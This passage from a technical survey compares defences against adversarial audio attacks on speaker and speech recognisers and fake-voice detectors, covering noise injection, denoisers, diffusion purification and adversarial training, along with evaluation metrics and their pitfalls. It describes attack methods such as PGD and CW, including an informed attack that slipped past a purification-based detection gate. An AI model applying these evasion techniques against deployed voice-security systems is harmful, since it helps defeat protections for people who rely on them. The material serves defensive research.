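When an attack has no size limit, the SNR of the perturbation is a more useful measure than accuracy. CW succeeded on every recording against Chen and colleagues' speaker identifier, at an average SNR of 55.9 dB. After adversarial training it still succeeded every time, but the average SNR fell to 37.0 dB, so the perturbation had almost nine times the amplitude.

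A lower SNR doesn't always mean a more noticeable attack, so Chen and colleagues also report PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the sound, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Adversarial training lowered the PESQ of the attacked recordings from 4.47 to 3.91, so the ninefold increase in amplitude did fairly little harm to the sound.

SNR also depends on the attacker's settings. On another undefended identifier, raising CW's margin κ from 0 to 50 lowered the SNR from 53.0 to 30.4 dB, a larger change than adversarial training produced. SNRs from papers that use different margins are therefore not comparable.

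If a defence stops most attacks, the SNR no longer measures how much noise an attack needs to succeed. When Chen and colleagues added feature compression to adversarial training, the SNR fell to 29.9 dB, but the identifier was still right on 96% of the attacked recordings.

### One score for both kinds of accuracy

Chen and colleagues combine clean accuracy A_b and attacked accuracy A_a in a harmonic mean, which they call the R1 score:

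$$R1 = \frac{2 A_b A_a}{A_b + A_a}$$

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is low if either one is low. A model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

The score depends heavily on which attacks go into A_a. In their tests without adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues averaged results over 22 attack settings, 12 of which were versions of PGD and a close relative that differed mainly in the number of rounds. The defence that averages neighbouring samples gave no protection against any of those 12, and its R1 was 39.8%. Counting each of the seven attack methods once, with CW at its weakest setting, would raise that R1 to 57%.

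R1 also gives clean and attacked recordings equal importance. A system with 99% clean and 60% attacked accuracy scores 74.7%, slightly less than one with 75% on both. Few users would prefer the second system, which makes 25 times as many errors in normal use.

### Small test sets

Attacks take so much computation that researchers often test on few recordings. Joshi and colleagues justify their 1,283 speaker recordings with the "rule of 30", which requires about 30 errors for a reliable error rate. Thirty errors in 1,283 recordings is 2.3%, so the test can't reliably separate defences whose accuracy is above 97.7%. For example, the vocoder's 99.5% clean accuracy means it made about six errors.

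Their speech recognition test used 100 recordings. They considered this sufficient because the undefended recogniser's clean WER was similar on the full test set (4.34%) and the smaller set (4.53%). Under seven rounds of PGD at ε = 0.001, however, WER was 22.4% on the full set and 25.9% on the smaller one. The same denoiser at the same noise level has a clean WER of 4.95% in one of their comparisons and 4.63% in another, probably because each run drew new noise. That 0.32-point difference is larger than the 0.2 points that adversarial fine-tuning appeared to add to clean WER.

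### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

A developer can combine the two kinds of error by asking what share of recordings attackers would have to alter before the defence reduced the total. Let q be that share. Let C₀ and C₁ be the clean error rates without and with the defence, and A₀ and A₁ the error rates under attack. The defence reduces total errors if

$$(1-q)\,C_1 + q\,A_1 < (1-q)\,C_0 + q\,A_0$$

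Write c = C₁ − C₀ for the clean loss and g = A₀ − A₁ for the robust gain. The condition becomes (1 − q)c < qg, and the two sides are equal at

$$q^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Joshi and colleagues' best defence for speech recognition, which combines a denoiser with adversarial training, raised clean WER from 4.53% to 5.70%. Under 500 rounds of PGD at ε = 0.01, it lowered WER from 97.81% to 25.40%. The break-even share is therefore

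$$q^* = \frac{1.17}{1.17 + 72.41} \approx 1.6\%$$

or about one recording in 63. At ε = 0.1, the defence lowered WER only from 100.59% to 82.84%, which raises the break-even share to 6.2%. The clean loss is also uncertain. The published percentages imply a test of about 2,050 words, so a rise of 1.17 points is only about 24 extra errors.

The table applies the formula to defences from earlier sections. Error rates are in per cent, and the vocoder's attacker has exact gradients.

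| Defence | Attack | Clean error | Error under attack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification: noise | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 0 → 2.0 | 97.7 → 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Speaker identification: adversarial training, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 0 → 2.8 | 97.7 → 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Speaker identification: vocoder | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 0 → 3.0 | 97.7 → 63.6 | 8.1 |
| Speaker identification: adversarial training, ε up to 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0 → 24.5 | 100 → 60.6 | 38.3 |
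| Fine-tuned recognisers: standard adversarial training | Transferred | 16.4 → 20.3 | 92.6 → 42.8 | 7.3 |
| DeepSpeech 2: noise in training | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 10.9 → 13.2 | 46.4 → 30.1 | 12.4 |
| DeepSpeech 2: noise in use | PGD, ε = 0.001 | 10.9 → 20.9 | 46.4 → 31.3 | 39.8 |

In most voice products, the share of recordings that are attacked is probably far below even the lowest of these figures. But the formula weights every error equally, and a successful attack can do much more damage than a misheard word. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes c/(c + kg). With k = 100, the recogniser defence that breaks even at 1.6% would be worthwhile if attackers altered more than about one recording in 6,200.

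Better attacks push the break-even share up, because they reduce the measured gain.

### The high price in speaker verification

Joshi and colleagues also tested the vocoder on speaker verification, with and without added noise of σ = 0.1. They used about 37,000 trials, each comparing a new recording with an earlier one of the claimed speaker. The attacker knew the earlier recording, altered only the new one and could compute exact gradients through the vocoder. The table gives the EER in per cent.

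| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.0001 | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 48.89 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Vocoder | 3.08 | 23.98 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 41.97 |
| Noise then vocoder | 21.29 | 22.28 | 27.89 | 49.48 | 21.23 |

The undefended system's EER came close to 50%, which is no better than chance, at ε = 0.0001, or about three steps of a 16-bit recording. The vocoder halved the EER at that perturbation size but was useless at ε = 0.001. Adding noise helped at ε = 0.001, but the combination rejected about one in five genuine speakers even without an attack. In speaker identification, the same noise level before the vocoder had left clean accuracy at 97.1%, probably because the identifier only had to pick the best match among 40 speakers it had trained on, while verification has to judge whether an unfamiliar voice matches closely enough.

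For noise and vocoder at ε = 0.001, the break-even formula gives

$$q^* = \frac{19.09}{19.09 + 22.11} \approx 46\%$$

This is only a loose guide, because EERs can't simply be averaged. Each EER in the table has its own threshold, but a real system uses one threshold for both clean and attacked recordings, so its error rate under attack could be well above 50%. Even so, few services could accept the loss of accuracy on clean speech. At ε = 0.0001, the vocoder alone breaks even at about 3.4%, and adding noise raises the break-even point to 42% while lowering the EER by only 1.7 points.

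### Training and running costs

Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Ten-round PGD would cause roughly this slowdown, since each training step runs the network forwards and backwards eleven times instead of once. Nafez and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown, of about seven times, when fine-tuning recognisers. Tsipras and colleagues add that robust training may need more data, which developers may not be able to get in languages with few transcribed recordings.

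Denoising and noise move much of the cost from training to use, as the table shows.

| Defence | Before use | For each recording |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attack every training batch | Nothing extra |
| Vocoder or autoencoder | Train one network on ordinary speech | One pass through that network |
| Defense-GAN | Train one network on ordinary speech | Hundreds or thousands of passes per block |
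| One noisy copy | Fine-tune on noisy speech | One random number per sample |
| Vote over n noisy copies | Fine-tune on noisy speech | n passes through the speech model |

Defense-GAN needs 3,000 forward and backward passes for every 80 frames if it takes 300 search steps from each of ten starting points. Voting over noisy copies also takes a lot of computation, but Joshi and colleagues found no benefit from using more than one copy in their speaker tests, so they avoided the extra computation.

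Training a denoiser on attacked recordings requires extra computation to generate them. Joshi and colleagues avoided months of training time by generating the recordings in advance. They also expected adversarial fine-tuning to need fewer passes through the data if it updated only the denoiser, which is much smaller than the recogniser. Each pass still requires computing gradients through both networks, so the computation saved depends on how many fewer passes are needed.

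Testing against informed attackers can be just as demanding. In verification, the attacker needs a separate perturbation for each earlier recording the system might compare with the new one. Joshi and colleagues used eight graphics cards for these tests, cut the new recordings to five seconds and left out two longer lists of trials. For identification, they chose a network about 16 times faster to attack than its full-sized version.

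## Adding noise and then removing it

A denoiser works best on the kind of noise it has learned to remove, and an attacker's perturbation is rarely of that kind. Adding noise first avoids this problem. Noise with ten times the amplitude of the perturbation makes up about 99% of the unwanted energy in the recording. The defender knows the type and level of this noise exactly, so they can train the denoiser on ordinary speech with the same noise added, without running any attack. The denoiser can then recover some of the accuracy lost to the added noise.

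### What happens to the perturbation

A simple filter shows why this can work. Suppose that speech typically has strength s at some frequency and the added noise has strength σ. If both vary according to bell curves, the best estimate of the speech multiplies the noisy value by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

The filter scales everything at that frequency by this factor, including the perturbation. Louder noise makes the filter remove more of both the perturbation and the speech. Only about 1% of the perturbation remains where the speech is ten times weaker than the noise, compared with 99% where it is ten times stronger. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore concentrate the perturbation where the speech is loud. Neural denoisers detect much subtler patterns, but they also keep whatever resembles speech.

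Noise at the levels that speech recognisers tolerate doesn't completely erase the perturbation. Suppose an observer has both the clean and the attacked recording and guesses which one a noisy copy came from. If both are equally likely, the best guess is right with probability Φ(‖δ‖/2σ). For one second of audio with every sample changed by 0.001, that is almost 100% at σ = 0.01 and 62% at σ = 0.2. A denoiser doesn't have the two originals to compare, so it may still treat the perturbation as noise, but this isn't guaranteed.

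### Denoising before the vote

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used this pairing to certify image classifiers that had never been trained on noise. Their system makes many noisy copies of the input, denoises each one, classifies it and takes a vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(D(x+\eta)) = c\big]$$

Here D is the denoiser, f the classifier and η the Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any classifier, so it also covers the denoiser and classifier combined, with the same formula for the certified radius. If a two-class classifier is right on 60% of noisy copies of an input, the radius is 0.25σ. If the denoiser raises that share to 95%, the radius becomes 1.64σ.

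The certificate holds only if the system adds the noise before denoising, at a level that doesn't depend on the recording, and takes votes over enough noisy copies to estimate the vote shares. If it added the noise after denoising, the certificate would cover changes to the denoised recording instead of the original. A poor denoiser shrinks the certified radius but doesn't invalidate it.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the original image and others to preserve the classifier's answer. The denoisers trained to preserve the answer gave better certificates in tests on small photographs. For classifiers that the defender can query but not inspect, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers.

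On a large set of photographs, adding a denoiser raised the share of images that an ordinary classifier could certify at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The share was 31% when the denoiser was trained on substitute classifiers. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%, so the denoiser provided much, but not all, of the benefit of retraining.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. It also used a very accurate classifier trained on extra images, so the denoiser may not account for all of the improvement.

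### Noise, filtering and voting for speech recognition

For speech recognition, Olivier and Raj added Gaussian noise and then removed it with an older kind of denoiser, a filter that estimates the ratio of speech to noise at each frequency and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates. A neural denoiser did worse, most likely because it had been trained to remove everyday noise instead of Gaussian noise.

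The full system makes 16 noisy copies of a recording, filters and transcribes each one, and then takes the word-by-word vote described earlier. More copies brought little improvement, and voting time grew faster than the number of copies.

Olivier and Raj tested DeepSpeech 2 and a transformer on audiobook recordings. The noise was typically 10 to 14 dB below the speech at σ = 0.01 and 7 to 11 dB below it at σ = 0.02. The table gives WER in per cent on speech with added noise but no adversarial attack.

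| System | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 27 | 63 |
| With filter | 17 | 33 |
| With filter and vote | 14 | 26 |
| Trained on noise | 11 | 16 |
| Trained on noise, with filter | 12 | 18 |
| Trained on noise, with vote | 9 | 12 |
| Transformer | 12 | 35 |
| With filter | 9.1 | 19 |
| With filter and vote | 8.1 | 15 |

Without noise, the word error rate (WER) was 9.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and 5.7% for the transformer. Filtering recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise, and voting recovered more. Voting without the filter lowered DeepSpeech 2's WER only from 63% to 50% at the higher noise level. Choosing the most frequent complete sentence from 100 copies gave a WER of 69%, worse than using one copy.

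The filter added nothing once DeepSpeech 2 had been fine-tuned on noise. A recogniser trained on noisy speech has already learned to recognise the words in it, and the filter may discard faint sounds that the recogniser could have used. Olivier and Raj therefore recommend filtering for developers who can't retrain the recogniser. The transformer's results make that option look more practical, because its WER at σ = 0.02 fell to 15% without retraining.

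They then attacked DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings, averaging the gradients over 16 noise draws. The next table gives WER under untargeted PGD with the perturbation 35 or 25 dB below the speech. In these WER columns, defences that involve noise use σ = 0.02. The last two columns show how loud the perturbation had to be in a targeted CW attack with no size limit.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | CW SNR (dB), σ = 0.01 | CW SNR (dB), σ = 0.02 |
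|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 63 | 100 | 27 | 27 |
| MP3 | 9 | 59 | 79 | 16 | 16 |
| Noise in training only | 13 | 46 | 83 | 19 | 15 |
| Noise in use only | 72 | 79 | 87 | 15 | 10 |
| Noise, filter | 41 | 44 | 62 | 10 | 5 |
| Noise, filter, vote | 36 | 40 | 56 | 10 | 5 |
| Noise in training and use | 19 | 35 | 64 | 14 | 8 |
| Noise in training and use, vote | 14 | 34 | 60 | 14 | 8 |

Training and running the recogniser with noise at σ = 0.02 raised the amplitude a targeted attacker needed by a factor of about nine. Combining noise with filtering raised it by a factor of almost 13. Voting didn't change the SNR required to attack either system, so its main benefit was fewer ordinary errors.

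The filter's lead in the last column may not be real. The attack computed its gradients as if the filter left the recording unchanged, so it put much of the perturbation into frequencies that the filter then turned down. An attacker with exact gradients could avoid those frequencies and might succeed with a quieter perturbation.

Olivier and Raj describe their strongest defence as robust to every attack that uses inaudible noise. The claim fits the targeted attacks better than the untargeted ones. They consider perturbations more than 20 to 25 dB below the speech hard to hear, but under untargeted attacks at 25 dB, both complete systems got more than half the words wrong. The test also used only 100 recordings, on which the system with filter and vote had a WER of 36% without an attack, compared with 26% on the full test set.

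### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual noising process. To use one as a defence, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) noised an image only part of the way and then ran the model in reverse. For a recording x₀, the result after n noising steps is

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_n}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}\; z$$

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱ starts near 1 and falls with every step, so the recording fades as the noise grows. Dividing by √ᾱ restores the recording to its original loudness and shows that the process amounts to adding noise with

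$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}{\bar{\alpha}_n}}$$

A network ε_θ, trained to predict the noise in x_n, then guides the way back. Each reverse step computes

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right) + \sqrt{\tilde{\beta}_n}\; z$$

Here β_n sets how much noise step n originally added. Each denoising step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, then adds a little fresh noise of variance β̃_n. The fresh noise gets smaller at each step, and after n steps the defender has a cleaned recording.

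A quicker method subtracts all the predicted noise at once. Carlini and colleagues found that image classifiers were more accurate after this single step than after the full sequence of steps. They suggest that all the information about the image is available at the first step, and that later steps can only lose some of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over repeated steps.

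*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the number of noising steps, or depth, must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the content. More noise always makes clean and attacked data harder to tell apart, but *NADD* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the model's output will return to the right answer.

Suppose clean data can only be +1 or −1. Gaussian noise pushes a +1 below zero 2.3% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 16% of the time at σ = 1. When that happens, a good denoiser will usually output −1. Similarly, a speech denoiser can turn a noisy "nine" into a clear "five".

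### AudioPure and the choice of depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to speech in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* and called it AudioPure. They used a diffusion model of one-second waveforms to protect a classifier of the ten spoken digits. Their attacker computed gradients through the whole reverse process.

With three noising steps, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under 100 rounds of PGD at ε = 0.002, compared with 71% for adversarial training. Under an L2 limit of 0.253, the norm of a change of 0.002 to every sample, AudioPure also kept 84%, compared with 65% for adversarial training. AudioPure lowered accuracy on clean audio from 100% to 97%, while adversarial training left it at 100%. Adversarial training also had higher accuracy against the query attack FAKEBOB, at 92% compared with 86% for AudioPure.

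The table shows how the best depth changed with the size of the attack. It gives accuracy in per cent under ten rounds of PGD, with the approximate σ for each depth.

| Noising steps | σ | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.008 | ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 94 | 76 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 90 | 89 | 70 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 84 | 83 | 84 | 69 |
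| 10 | 0.074 | 67 | 66 | 68 | 63 |

The best σ was five times ε for the smallest attack but about 2.4 times ε for the largest. At ten steps, accuracy hardly depended on the attack, because most of the errors came from the purification itself. A defender who doesn't know the attack's size has to accept either extra errors on small attacks or little protection from large ones.

Adding noise before denoising worked much better than denoising alone. Wu and colleagues trained a TasNet, the network Joshi and colleagues had used on attacked speech, to denoise recordings without adding noise first. With this defence, accuracy fell to 1% after 70 rounds of PGD.

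AudioPure did less well on another set of four keywords with recordings of varying length. Accuracy there was 91% on clean recordings and 61% under only ten rounds of attack.

Wu and colleagues also computed certificates, using single-step denoising and votes over 100,000 copies. At a noise level of 0.5, they certified 40% of recordings at a radius of 0.25, which covers a change of about 0.002 to every sample. A classifier trained on noisy recordings reached 39%. At a radius of 1, the figures were 21% and 14%. These radii are far larger than are feasible for speech recognition, but the noise was so loud that the certified system classified only 45% of unattacked digits correctly. AudioPure's normal version uses much quieter noise and a single copy, so it still classifies 97% correctly but has no certificate.

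### Noise with and without the denoising step

By July 2026, researchers were asking whether the denoising step was worth including. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues compared the complete AudioPure with a version that only adds the noise. They ran 50 iterations of the MI-FGSM attack without taking the defence into account. Without a purifier, the verification system had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.25% on clean recordings and 69.35% on attacked ones.

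| Noising steps | Clean EER: noise only | Clean EER: noise and denoising | Attacked EER: noise only | Attacked EER: noise and denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 4.05 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 6.40 | 5.95 | 7.00 |

The denoising step barely helped under attack and slightly raised the clean EER at every depth. With one noising step, denoising also made the system about 11 times slower. Scaling the recording down as the noising formula does, without adding noise, gave no protection. These results are the basis for the study's conclusion that AudioPure's protection comes mostly from the noise.

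However, Bai and colleagues' measurements of sound quality suggest that AudioPure had hardly denoised the recordings. In attacked recordings, the ratio of speech to distortion was 12.42 dB after adding noise with σ = 0.01 and 12.49 dB after AudioPure, whose single step adds noise at about the same level. AudioPure's diffusion model came from work on spoken digits, which may explain why it did so little for longer recordings of interviews. The comparison therefore shows only that an ineffective denoiser adds little.

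Another part of the study gives better evidence. Bai and colleagues built PnP, a network that predicts a noise pattern for each recording and mixes it with Gaussian noise. They trained it on clean and attacked recordings to keep the speaker's vector close to the original. They also trained a diffusion denoiser to remove this noise. The table compares attacks that did not account for the defence with attacks that computed gradients through it. Both used 50 rounds of MI-FGSM. All figures are EERs in per cent.

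| Defence | Clean | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| PnP, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |
| PnP, one step, then its denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 20.60 |

PnP's denoiser removed noise and improved the sound for listeners, raising the ratio of speech to distortion from 13.1 to 21.1 dB and the PESQ quality score from 1.61 to 3.59. But it made the output worse for both models. It raised the EER in all three columns, nearly doubling it against the informed attacker, and raised Whisper's WER from 3.1% to 4.8% on a separate set of clean audiobook recordings. That may be partly because PnP's noise was designed to help the verification system, and the denoiser removed it.

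AudioPure had a far lower EER than plain noise under the informed attacks, but the denoiser may have made the attacker's gradients less useful without making the system much safer. The two defences had almost the same effect on the sound, so it is hard to see why one would be four times as robust. Testing AudioPure on the perturbations made against plain noise would help to settle this.

The 41.60% for plain noise is also odd, because the same perturbations produced an EER of only 2.40% when Bai and colleagues removed the noise. An attack that works across many noise draws should usually work to some extent without noise too. If the perturbations were instead tuned to particular draws, plain noise would be a stronger defence with fresh draws than the test suggests.

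### Adjusting the strength to each recording

With a single depth, clean recordings receive as much noise as attacked ones, although only the attacked ones need cleaning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, improved results on images by adding less noise to inputs that their diffusion model estimated to be cleaner. Bai and colleagues tried this with AudioPure and found no benefit. The average EER under MI-FGSM rose from 3.58% to 3.85%, and processing took more than 20 times as long.

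Fake-voice detection has more to gain from such selectivity, because heavy cleaning can remove the faint traces that give synthetic speech away. In October 2026, Kayhan and Yan presented a method for this task, DGAP, in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. It first purifies a copy of the recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score for "genuine" falls:

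$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat{v})$$

Here v is the recording, v̂ is the lightly purified copy and s is the score. Light purification tends to lower an attacked fake's inflated score substantially, but changes an unattacked recording's score little. If the drop exceeds a threshold set on unattacked recordings, DGAP purifies the original again at a much greater depth. Otherwise, the detector receives the original unchanged.

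Kayhan and Yan tested three detectors on 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings. They attacked only the fakes, using CW and two forms of PGD, without taking the defence into account. The table gives EERs in per cent, and those under attack are averages over the three attacks. "Fixed diffusion" means purifying every recording to the same depth.

| Defence | AASIST: clean | Attacked | RawGAT-ST: clean | Attacked | Res-TSSDNet: clean | Attacked |
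|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 52.6 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 2.2 | 48.7 |
| Noise only | 9.8 | 26.9 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Rounding | 4.1 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 14.6 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| Fixed diffusion | 4.1 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 25.2 |
| DGAP | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 |

Here, unlike in speaker verification, adding noise and then denoising worked much better under attack than adding noise alone on two of the three detectors. The comparison isn't exact because the plain noise was added to the waveform, while the diffusion model worked on spectrograms. Still, it suggests that the value of denoising depends on how well the model behind it handles noise. AASIST and Res-TSSDNet performed poorly on noisy audio even without an attack.

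DGAP's advantage over fixed diffusion comes largely from not purifying genuine speech. On AASIST's development data, purifying every recording at DGAP's greater depth gave an EER of 24.4% under one form of PGD, compared with 9.3% when DGAP purified only the suspicious ones. Most attacked fakes received the same treatment in both cases, but the EER also depends on the scores of genuine recordings, which deep purification distorts.

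Kayhan and Yan chose the depths and threshold using development recordings attacked with the same three methods, so the results don't show how DGAP handles an unfamiliar kind of attack. DGAP also cleans only the strength of each frequency and keeps the recording's original phase. All three detectors work on waveforms, so a perturbation that acts mainly through the phase might survive.

An attacker who knows about DGAP can try to keep the score from falling during the light purification. Kayhan and Yan's informed attack did this and reduced the share of attacked fakes that DGAP flagged from over 90% to about a third. On AASIST, the attacked EER was 25.0% for DGAP, 26.7% for fixed diffusion and 16.7% for rounding. On RawGAT-ST, it was 13.3% for DGAP and 14.2% for fixed diffusion. With only 120 fakes and 120 genuine recordings, the differences between DGAP and fixed diffusion amount to one or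 two recordings of each kind. The attack used approximate gradients and 20 rounds, so a stronger one could raise all these EERs.

Light purification alone took 6 to 9 seconds per recording on a professional graphics card, and deep purification took 24 to 45 seconds. Unattacked recordings took 8 to 15 seconds on average, which is too slow for a live call.

Adding plain noise takes almost no time, and the resulting change in score may work as a first check for attacks. In Bai and colleagues' speaker tests, this change identified 94.6% of attacked recordings with a false alarm rate of 1%, almost the same as the 94.8% for AudioPure. However, plain noise disturbs some fake-voice detectors so much that the check might cause many more false alarms there.

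## Combining adversarial training with a denoiser or with noise

A developer can run adversarial training on a system that already contains a denoiser or adds noise. Each training step then attacks the complete system and corrects the weaknesses it exposes. This can harden a denoiser that an informed attacker would otherwise exploit. Random noise also makes the training examples more varied.

### Hardening the denoiser

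A denoiser trained on its own learns to undo perturbations computed in advance, not the new ones that an informed attacker computes through it. In Schwarzer and colleagues' attacks on four denoisers, model size made little difference to robustness. The most resistant denoiser held up because its gradients often grew beyond 10³⁰, which disrupted the attacker's calculations. Other attacks can usually get around this kind of protection.

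In their 2022 work on speech recognition, Joshi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the denoiser inside the complete system. If g is the denoiser with weights φ and f is the recogniser with weights θ, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In each step, PGD attacks the denoiser and recogniser as if they were one network. One version freezes the recogniser's weights, as in the formula, and another trains both networks.

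The training objective penalizes leftover perturbation only as far as it damages the speech model's output, as with the image denoiser trained on its target network's responses. PGD generates new perturbations as the denoiser changes. The objective does not require the denoised audio to sound natural.

### Six versions of one recogniser

Joshi and colleagues tested these methods on a recogniser built around a Conformer, a network that combines convolution with the attention mechanism of a transformer. They attacked 100 audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech test set, choosing for each a target phrase about as long as the true transcript. All the attacks computed gradients through the defence in place.

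The table gives WER in per cent. The "Phrase" column measures WER against the attacker's phrase, so higher is better for the defender. The other columns measure WER against the true text. Every defended system adds noise with σ = 0.001.

| System | Clean | PGD, 7 rounds, ε = 0.01 | PGD, 500 rounds, ε = 0.01 | Same attack, phrase | PGD, 500 rounds, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
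| Undefended | 4.53 | 63.63 | 97.81 | 40.71 | 100.59 | 74.84 |
| Noise only | 4.78 | 65.68 | 101.41 | 16.37 | 101.22 | 79.23 |
| Separately trained denoiser | 4.63 | 40.61 | 94.05 | 55.40 | 92.44 | 81.72 |
| Adversarially trained recogniser | 4.97 | 40.42 | 68.84 | 91.07 | 101.95 | 82.30 |
| Both trained jointly | 5.17 | 12.19 | 62.36 | 97.94 | 96.25 | 21.40 |
| Only the denoiser trained in tandem | 5.70 | 10.29 | 25.40 | 100.05 | 82.84 | 90.05 |

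Training only the denoiser gave by far the best result against a 500-round attack at ε = 0.01. The model still transcribed about three in four words correctly, and none of the attacker's chosen phrase appeared in the transcript.

Most of this difference appears only in the longer attack. After seven rounds of PGD, the last two systems were only two points apart. Even 500 rounds may be too few, since WER rose so much between 7 and 500. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of rounds and checking that the attack does no better. Joshi and colleagues report results only for 7 and 500 rounds.

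They froze the recogniser because adversarial fine-tuning can make it worse on clean speech. But the frozen version had the highest clean WER, although it was only 0.53 points worse than joint training, or about 11 words. Freezing did improve robustness, and they don't explain why. Perhaps the fixed recogniser gave the denoiser a stable target, whereas in joint training the two networks could adapt to each other in ways that worked only against short attacks.

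Protection was much weaker at ε = 0.1, where the best WER under 500 rounds was 82.8%. This ε is five times the largest that Joshi and colleagues used when fine-tuning the recogniser, and they point out that ordinary noise this loud would also seriously impair recognition. Their headline result for the best system, a 45-point reduction in WER, is the average of a 72-point reduction at ε = 0.01 and an 18-point reduction at ε = 0.1.

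At ε = 0.1, one step of FGSM damaged the frozen version's transcript more than 500 rounds of PGD did. This may also be a sign of hidden gradients, because the longer attack should be stronger. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both attacks were meant to produce a target phrase and damaged the true text only as a side effect. FGSM also changes every sample by the full 0.1, which adds a lot of noise in itself.

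The other sign is that 500 rounds of the attack at ε = 0.1 produced almost none of the attacker's phrase. The WER measured against that phrase was 93.2%, compared with 16.5% on the undefended recogniser. A perturbation at ε = 0.1 can be louder than the speech, so an attacker should have a lot of freedom to cover the original words with other sounds. The attack may have got stuck. An untargeted attack and one that doesn't use gradients would help settle whether it did, but Joshi and colleagues ran neither.

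### How much each part contributes

The added noise accounts for much of the protection against small perturbations. Under seven rounds of PGD at ε = 0.001, the best combination lowered WER from 25.9% to 5.2%. Noise alone lowered it to 10.5%, about three-quarters of that improvement.

At ε = 0.01, noise alone did not improve recognition of the true text. It seemed to help the attacker, since WER against the attacker's chosen phrase fell from 40.7% to 16.4% under 500 rounds of attack. Noise could still help once the other components have been trained with it, but Joshi and colleagues tested none of their trained systems without noise.

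A rough calculation shows how well the denoiser and adversarial training work together. Compared with noise alone, the separately trained denoiser lowered WER under 500 rounds at ε = 0.01 by 7.4 points, and adversarial training of the recogniser lowered it by 32.6 points. If these gains simply added up, the two together would give

$$101.4 - 7.4 - 32.6 = 61.4\%$$

Joint training gave 62.4%, about as good as predicted from the combination's parts. Training only the denoiser gave 25.4%, 36 points better than predicted, even though the recogniser had no adversarial training. This result is better evidence for adversarially training a denoiser than for combining two finished defences.

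It may not depend on denoising. The attacker faces one long network whose first part is the denoiser. Any extra layers in front of the recogniser might work as well if they were trained adversarially, without first being trained to clean up recordings. Joshi and colleagues did not test this.

Freezing the recogniser instead of training it leaves the original intact, so a developer can bypass the denoiser for trusted recordings and avoid the extra errors it causes on clean speech.

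### Random inputs as training material

Adversarial training uses the same recordings many times. If the system also changes each recording at random, the network trains on a new version in every pass, and the attack produces a different perturbation. Chen and colleagues argue that this variety makes the training examples more representative of the speech the network will process in use. Their argument is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that robustly trained networks perform much better on their training images than on new ones.

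Chen and colleagues tested the idea on AudioNet, a convolutional network that identifies 251 speakers. They trained it for 300 passes through 25,652 recordings, using ten-step PGD at ε = 0.002, and tested it on 2,887 other recordings of the same people. Each transformation was part of the network during training and testing.

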